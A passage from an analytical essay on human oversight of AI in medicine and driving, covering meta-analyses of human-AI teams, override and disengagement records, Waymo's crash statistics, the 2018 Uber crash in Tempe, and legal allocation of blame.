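On the hotel reviews, AI advice raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they were still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. Only the bird task showed complementarity, meaning that people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone.

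Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 such results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each difference with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. Human-AI pairs beat people working alone by 0.64, which would move an average person above about 74% of unaided people. But pairs did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone.

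Pairs outperformed the person by 0.46 when the person alone was more accurate than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was more accurate. People made the final decision in over 95% of these arrangements. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are more accurate than an AI are also better at judging when to follow it, though they didn't test this.

Comparing a pair with the better of its two members is also slightly unfair to the pair. If a person and a program are equally accurate, one will still score higher by chance in any given experiment, and the pair is then compared with that higher score. This could account for part of a shortfall as small as 0.23.

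### Newer AI

Most of those experiments used older AI that didn't generate text or images, so they provide little evidence about language models. The shortfall may already have been shrinking, because *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

But the shortfall reappears in a newer analysis limited to generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The 0.35 figure rests on only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The analysis also left out papers awaiting peer review, so many of the models in it are probably out of date.

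These are averages over very different tasks, and some pairs do much better. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with OpenAI's GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than GPT-4o when each model worked alone, but the gap was small when people used them. Llama raised people's scores by 16 percentage points and GPT-4o by 24.

Evidence from medicine is more limited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always outperform it.

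People may do badly in these experiments partly because they are rarely told when they are wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 gave people the correct answers as they worked. Pairs tended to do better in those studies. When the AI explained its answers, pairs showed a shortfall of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it, although the gain could be due to chance. No study varied feedback on purpose, so some other difference between the studies may explain these results.

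If feedback helps, radiologists will find it hard to benefit, because a missed cancer may take years to appear. A hospital could plant old mammograms with known outcomes in the queue, both to test whether readers copy the program and to tell them promptly when they and the program were wrong.

### Choosing the comparison

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians alone. That is a reasonable test where the law requires a physician to decide. It is a poor test for a hospital deciding whether software may clear some images without a physician reading them, because physicians with AI can outperform physicians alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

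*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* is a review that pooled 23 studies. With AI, clinicians' sensitivity rose from 66% to 79% and their specificity from 82% to 87%, though the overall gain in accuracy was not statistically significant in the review's analysis. Even if the gain is real, these figures only compare clinicians with and without AI, so we can't tell from them whether the software would have done better without the clinicians.

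A programme considering a new procedure should also compare it with its current one. MASAI did this, so its results show what a Swedish programme would gain by switching, but not how much the radiologists added to the AI.

The outcome a study measures matters as much as the comparison it makes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance instead of what happened to patients.

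### What to record

A hospital needs its own records because staff, software and patients keep changing after a trial ends. For each case, it should keep the machine's output, the clinician's judgement before and after seeing that output, the final decision, the time taken and, once known, the correct diagnosis. These records show how often clinicians overrode the machine, how often its output changed their minds, and whether the clinician or the machine was right.

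Sánchez proposes studying override rates as a safety indicator but stresses that nobody has yet validated them for this. A rate alone can't show whether overrides help. For example, two hospitals could have the same rate even if overrides mostly corrected the AI's errors at one and mostly introduced errors at the other.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Machine's errors | 80 | 30 |
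| Errors that staff corrected | 60 | 10 |
| Correct outputs that staff overturned | 20 | 70 |
| Override rate | 8% | 8% |
| Errors in the final decisions | 40 | 90 |

Staff at Hospital A halve the machine's errors, while staff at Hospital B triple them. A falling override rate is ambiguous, because the machine may have improved or the staff may have stopped checking it.

Hospitals discover needless recalls long before most missed cancers. A hospital that checks its records after three months will therefore see the needless recalls a radiologist ordered after the program cleared a woman, but few of the cancers she missed by dismissing the program's flags. It may wrongly conclude that she should override the program less often when it clears a woman and more often when it flags one.

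Tests should record time because an accurate answer can come too late or take more staff time than it is worth. Wang and colleagues pooled three studies and found almost no average difference in time with a language model, but the uncertainty ranged from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost. A hospital should count the wait for a panel as well as the minutes spent reading.

Override records leave out the cases that the machine never refers to a person. To check those, the hospital has to review a random sample of them. If the machine errs at a rate p, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n is 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 cases therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

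Measuring rare errors requires far larger samples. In MASAI's first results, radiologists found cancer in about one in 5,000 low-scoring images. If software cleared such images alone, reviewers would have to check about 15,000 of them and find no missed cancers to be confident that the miss rate was below one in 5,000.

### A sepsis alert that hospitals had not tested

Sánchez reports that hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63.

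The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The area is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing, and the sepsis model's area was closer to 0.5.

An AUC doesn't show how a program performs at the threshold a hospital uses. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that two systems with the same AUC can behave very differently at that threshold. At the threshold tested, the sepsis model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

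By those figures, about 66 of every 1,000 hospital stays involved sepsis. The model would alert staff to 22 of them and miss the other 44. It would also raise about 159 false alarms, roughly seven for each case it caught.

Staff could have correctly rejected 88% of these alerts, so a low override rate would have been a bad sign. But even a complete record of their responses would have left out the 44 missed patients, because there was no alert for them. Individual clinicians couldn't easily notice the problem either, since they saw one patient at a time. The validation covered a single hospital network, so the figures may differ elsewhere.

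### New hospitals and new versions

A good result at one hospital is weak evidence about the next. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled 14 studies of AI working alone and found an average AUC of 0.890. That average is fairly certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.858 to 0.915. But a new programme's result would probably fall within a much wider range, from 0.731 to 0.960. A programme at the bottom of that range would be far less useful than the average suggests.

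Software updates can change the results even at the same hospital. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms from 2009 to 2018, which radiologists had originally read without the software.

| Images with the top score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
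|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening (737) | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers (200) | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |
| Radiologists' false alarms (3,071) | 774 (25.2%) | 963 (31.4%) |
| All images (117,709) | 11,963 (10.1%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |

The newer version was clearly better at flagging cancers that radiologists had found, but no better at flagging those that surfaced later. The update would therefore do little for a hospital that wants software to catch cancers that two radiologists miss. It might help more where the software replaces one of the two radiologists, because one of them had called the image normal in 23 of the 58 cancers that newly received the top score.

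Totals also hide changes to individual cases. The update raised 58 of the cancers found at screening to the top score and lowered 11 others from it. Among the interval cancers, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it.

The threshold may also need resetting after an update. If every image that scores 10 goes to a panel, as in the German test of a third reader, the new version would send the panel 642 more images from this group. It also gave the top score to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had wrongly recalled, so it might make radiologists more confident in some of their false alarms.

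Hospitals can catch much of this by running each new version on a fixed set of old mammograms before use, and by watching recalls and missed cancers afterwards. The MASAI team plans to run a similar test before use with the trial's images.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

In driving, the closest equivalent to an override record is a count of disengagements, which occur when a test driver takes over from the software or the software gives up control. This count has the same weakness as an override rate, even though a low number per mile looks reassuring.

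Suppose one company's cars drive 10,000 miles in a city centre and its test drivers take over 20 times, but only one takeover prevents a crash. Another company's cars drive 10,000 miles on quiet roads, and its test drivers take over four times, preventing a crash each time. The second company's software is more dangerous, even though it had fewer takeovers and easier roads. The company could reduce its takeovers further by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over, but that would make testing riskier.

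A more useful record would estimate what the car would have done if nobody had intervened, for instance by simulating the next few seconds. It would also include cases when the driver should have taken over but did not. Once a company removes its test drivers, nobody in the car can disengage the software. The closest substitute for counting disengagements is counting requests to remote staff, but companies keep the rate of these requests secret.

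### How many miles are enough

Crashes are a more direct measure of safety, but deaths are too rare to settle the matter quickly. Suppose people drive with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate in the mid-2010s. By the rule of three, a fleet needs

3 / 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to give 95% confidence that its rate is lower. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

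By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the car, so its fleet has only just reached the distance needed for such a test. The national rate is also a poor comparison for its cars because it includes freeways and country roads. And Waymo changed its software many times over those miles, so the record of the old versions doesn't automatically apply to a new one.

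Counting injuries gives an answer much sooner than counting deaths because injuries are more common. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a fleet would need to drive only about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it was safer. But fewer injuries don't guarantee fewer deaths, since software might avoid most minor crashes and still make a rare, catastrophic mistake.

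### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest comparison, which counts crashes regardless of fault, strongly favors its cars:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The benchmark comes from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same cities. Waymo leaves out freeways and adjusts for the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to the police. Without that increase, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

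The choice of benchmark has a larger effect on comparisons between cities. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, mostly because the human rates differ.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, reached a similar overall result. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Over nearly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. The data end in December 2024, so they don't cover Waymo's recent growth.

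Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) adds that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and that Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. San Francisco has the largest reduction by Waymo's own injury measure but a much smaller one than Phoenix by the institute's broader measure, a difference that a single percentage for "safety" hides.

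The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported two limits of the institute's study. Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the study period, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Robotaxis also often travel empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure, which lowers their injury rate regardless of how well they drive. Empty trips do not affect the 68% figure, because it counts crashes whether or not anybody was hurt.

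The average human driver is also a modest standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. That average is the right comparison for estimating the effect of replacing a typical mix of drivers with robotaxis. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober, experienced taxi driver would need to compare the robotaxi with sober, experienced drivers.

None of these figures measures the software alone. Waymo counts a mile as driverless when nobody is driving from inside the car, even if a remote agent answered a question along the way. The fleet's record therefore reflects both the crashes that agents' answers prevent and those that wrong answers cause, so the figures compare human drivers with Waymo's cars and staff together. That comparison is what matters to someone crossing the road, but it can't show whether the software would be as safe with fewer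 agents, or whether the agents make it safer at all.

To test whether the arrangement works, Waymo would have to record what the software would have done without each of the agent's answers and compare that with what happened. It would also have to count more than crashes. The car that passed the school bus in Austin hit nobody, so the agent's wrong answer didn't raise the crash rate.

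## Settling who is responsible for a shared decision

A good safety record doesn't settle who is responsible when a shared decision harms someone. Police, courts and newspapers usually look first at the person nearest to the harm, such as the driver or the doctor. A designer should therefore ask in advance whether the person who will be blamed has the time, information and power to prevent the harm.

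### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber paid to supervise the car, was in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did:

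| Time before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Vehicle | Predicted no conflict |
| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds | Unknown object or vehicle, changing several times | Predicted no conflict |
| 2.6 seconds | Bicycle | Predicted no conflict |
| 1.5 seconds | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 seconds | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency but held back from braking for one second |
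| 0.2 seconds | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded its record of her movement, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber deliberately included the one-second pause to avoid violent braking for false alarms. It relied on the driver to act during the pause, but the car gave her no signal that the pause had begun. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not if it could only make the impact less severe.

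Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

Uber had removed several other protections. It had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the car's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's path and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car, which left one person to watch the road and log unusual events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the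 recordings. Even so, they had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy in less than a year, so Uber knew that drivers broke it.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

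Only the driver faced criminal charges. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. By then, the company had settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the driver, with negligent homicide in 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

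### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for an operator whom people blame for an accident over which she had only limited control. By absorbing the blame, she protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which was misleading. Managers had also put off fixing a pipe that had been clogging for weeks.

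Operators aren't blamed after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that by then investigators had spent months establishing the cause. Operators are most exposed to blame just after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has examined the design. A recent example is the "human error" headline about a Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin. Waymo had designed a procedure in which one wrong answer was enough to cause the mistake.

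Vasquez only partly fits the idea. She had a clear view, working brakes and enough time, so she had more control than the concept assumes. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, treats her streaming as an example of attention fading during passive monitoring. But according to phone records, the show was already playing when the trip began, so her attention didn't simply fade on the way. However, she had completed the route 73 times before, and may have learned from those trips that watching the road was unnecessary.

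Her fault also doesn't reduce Uber's, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to share out. Excusing supervisors altogether would remove one reason for them to pay attention. But punishing Vasquez did nothing to make Uber's cars safer. Uber made them safer by removing the one-second pause, making the software keep its record of a person's movement, and putting a second employee back in each car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

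### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" is a standard for judging whether people are really in charge of an automated system. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in 2013 in debates about autonomous weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that bear on them. Tracing requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one designer or user who understands its abilities and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

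Liu and Xu explain that these conditions adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and that they accept as their own.

The car in Tempe failed the tracking condition. The reason to stop for a person applies wherever she crosses, but the software could respond to it only near a crosswalk. It did respond to another human reason, Uber's wish to avoid false alarms. Whether the car met the tracing condition is less clear. Vasquez knew that she had to watch the road, so the death can partly be traced to her. But she couldn't know that the software had detected an emergency and was waiting for her to act. The engineers knew about this pause, but they relied on a driver whose attention hardly anyone checked.

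Suppose a doctor dismisses an alert from the Epic Sepsis Model, described in the previous section, and the patient dies of sepsis. The hospital's records now show a correct warning and her decision to ignore it. They show less readily that only about one alert in eight is correct. She may still deserve some blame, since a 12% chance of sepsis may well justify a blood test. But if the hospital sends her more alerts than she has time to investigate, she has to dismiss some of them, and she becomes the moral crumple zone for the hospital's choice. The model tracks the relevant facts badly because it ranks patients poorly. Tracing leads past the doctor to the managers who could have tested the model on old records before switching it on.

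Critics object that meaningful human control is too vague to put into law. Liu and Xu report that it has no generally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective. Tracking also leaves open whose reasons count when a passenger wants to hurry and a cyclist wants more room. A company could try to satisfy tracing formally by naming a well-trained employee, then give her too little time to act. The concept's main advantage is that it doesn't require a person to be driving. A driverless car could meet both the tracking and tracing conditions if it responds properly to the people around it and its makers understand and answer for what it does.

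### A jury divides the blame

An American civil jury can hold both a driver and a company responsible. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

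In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. The award against the company included $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

McGee could have prevented the crash, and Tesla argued that he had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. But Tesla could have acted years earlier to make such a crash less likely. The plaintiffs argued that it had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Evidence shows that people supervise reliable automation badly, so a carmaker can foresee that some drivers will stop watching. A verdict that blames both the driver and the carmaker is consistent with that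 evidence.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. Several outside groups, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. The Chamber argues that the verdict would expand the law by requiring carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Its concern about predictability is reasonable, since a carmaker can't easily design for a duty that a jury defines after the crash. But if courts required only what is already standard, an entire industry could avoid liability by leaving out the same safeguard.

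The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would cut the punitive award to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

### Britain's user-in-charge

The United Kingdom has settled much of this question in law, before any crash happens. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving if it is safe enough. While the authorised feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", and prosecutors generally can't charge them with offences that arise from how the car drives. A company must take responsibility for the car's driving and faces fines or the loss of the car's authorisation if the car doesn't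 meet the required standard. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

The user-in-charge keeps duties that she can carry out, such as insuring the car and staying fit to drive. She must also take over when the car properly signals her to, and she loses her immunity when the time allowed for this runs out. If that time were 10 seconds, some of the distracted drivers in the German insurers' simulator study would have become responsible for the car's driving before they first checked the speedometer.

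Under an earlier law, from 2018, the car's insurer compensates victims without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

The Act protects users of authorised self-driving cars, so it wouldn't have covered McGee, who was using driver assistance, or probably Vasquez, who was supervising a prototype. The people whose task is closest to the one Bainbridge called "impossible" are still responsible for the driving. The Act does help them by making it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could lead people to think the car drives itself.

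### Blame for following and for refusing

A doctor can be blamed both for following wrong advice from an AI and for rejecting correct advice. If she follows a program that has missed a cancer, she can't excuse herself just by blaming the program, because she was responsible for the diagnosis. If she overrules a program that has found the cancer, the patient's lawyer has a record of the warning she dismissed.

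Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might react in a 2025 experiment published in NEJM AI. They asked 1,334 American adults to consider a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The participants read different versions of what the AI had found. The table shows how many sided with the patient:

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
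|---|---:|---:|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Compared with using no AI, disagreeing with a correct AI raised the share of participants who blamed the radiologist by about 17 percentage points in one case and 14 in the other. Agreeing with a wrong AI lowered it by only 6 and 2 points, which could be due to chance. The AI therefore added much more legal risk when it was right than it removed when it was wrong. Telling participants how often the AI made mistakes reduced the blame, at least in the brain bleed case.

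In a 2021 study, Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received treatment advice from an AI. Participants judged her more favorably when she accepted advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give unusual care did not help her in the same way.

These results give doctors a reason to defer to the program even when they think it is wrong. If PRAIM's radiologists had feared a lawsuit over each warning they rejected, they might have sent all those cases for further review and recalled many more healthy women. A hospital could reduce this pressure by recording why the radiologist rejected a warning and how often the program's warnings are false.

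The mock jurors are an imperfect guide to real trials because they read only a short summary, heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate as a jury. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury, although lawyers consider likely verdicts when they settle.

### What the law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

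The EU postponed these duties in 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as triage of emergency patients, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through separate rules for approving vehicles.

In the United States, the federal 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports a clinician's decisions from regulation as a medical device if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so doesn't have to rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so a mammogram program remains a device, but a program that suggests diagnoses from written notes may qualify. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list.

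The exemption depends on what the clinician can review, which may differ from what she has time to review in a short consultation. It also assumes that a program's stated reasons help her judge its answer, but they don't always.

Htin criticises oversight laws, including Article 14, for requiring a human to be present without ensuring that she is able to oversee. This is a little unfair to the AI Act, which does mention understanding, training and authority. But neither article sets a minimum time per case, a maximum workload or a share of errors that the overseer must be able to catch. A hospital could train a radiologist well and still give her too many images to check properly.

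While the Act was still a proposal, the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton raised a different objection, that such rules imply the human is right whenever a human and a machine disagree. It gives the example of a delivery truck that pulls over when it detects that its driver is asleep. In that case, the machine should prevail. Article 14 is compatible with this in principle, because it requires only that a person be able to override the system. But a company worried about complying may find it simplest to let the person decide every time.

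### Paying for the capacity to oversee

Htin would use negligence law to make companies provide that capacity. American courts sometimes judge negligence with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

B < P × L.

Suppose reviewing recordings of test drivers would cost a company $200,000 a year and lower the annual chance of a fatal crash from 3% to 1%. If the loss from such a crash is $15 million, the review prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × $15 million = $300,000 a year. The company is negligent if it skips the review to save $200,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why responsibility can depend on whether the company reviewed the recordings, and not only on why the driver looked away.

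A doctor can check an AI's finding without seeing the pattern it detected, by ordering an ultrasound or a biopsy at a cost the hospital can estimate. Htin therefore overstates the difficulty in arguing that the burden of checking approaches infinity when the program detects patterns that no clinician can see. If the hospital knows how often the program's flags are correct, it can use the formula to determine whether a further test is worthwhile.

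Htin proposes that hospitals and other users design the work around what people can do and train them on how the system fails. If a harm could not be explained, a court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer showed that it had followed a recognised safety standard. Both users and developers would have to monitor the system in use and report serious failures. Following a standard could become another paperwork exercise, in which the file is complete but the overseer still has no time to oversee the system.

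Regulators could plant errors to test how well an overseer can catch them at the normal pace of work. If trained overseers catch only 20% of the planted errors, the company should change the task before it holds any individual overseer responsible for missed errors.
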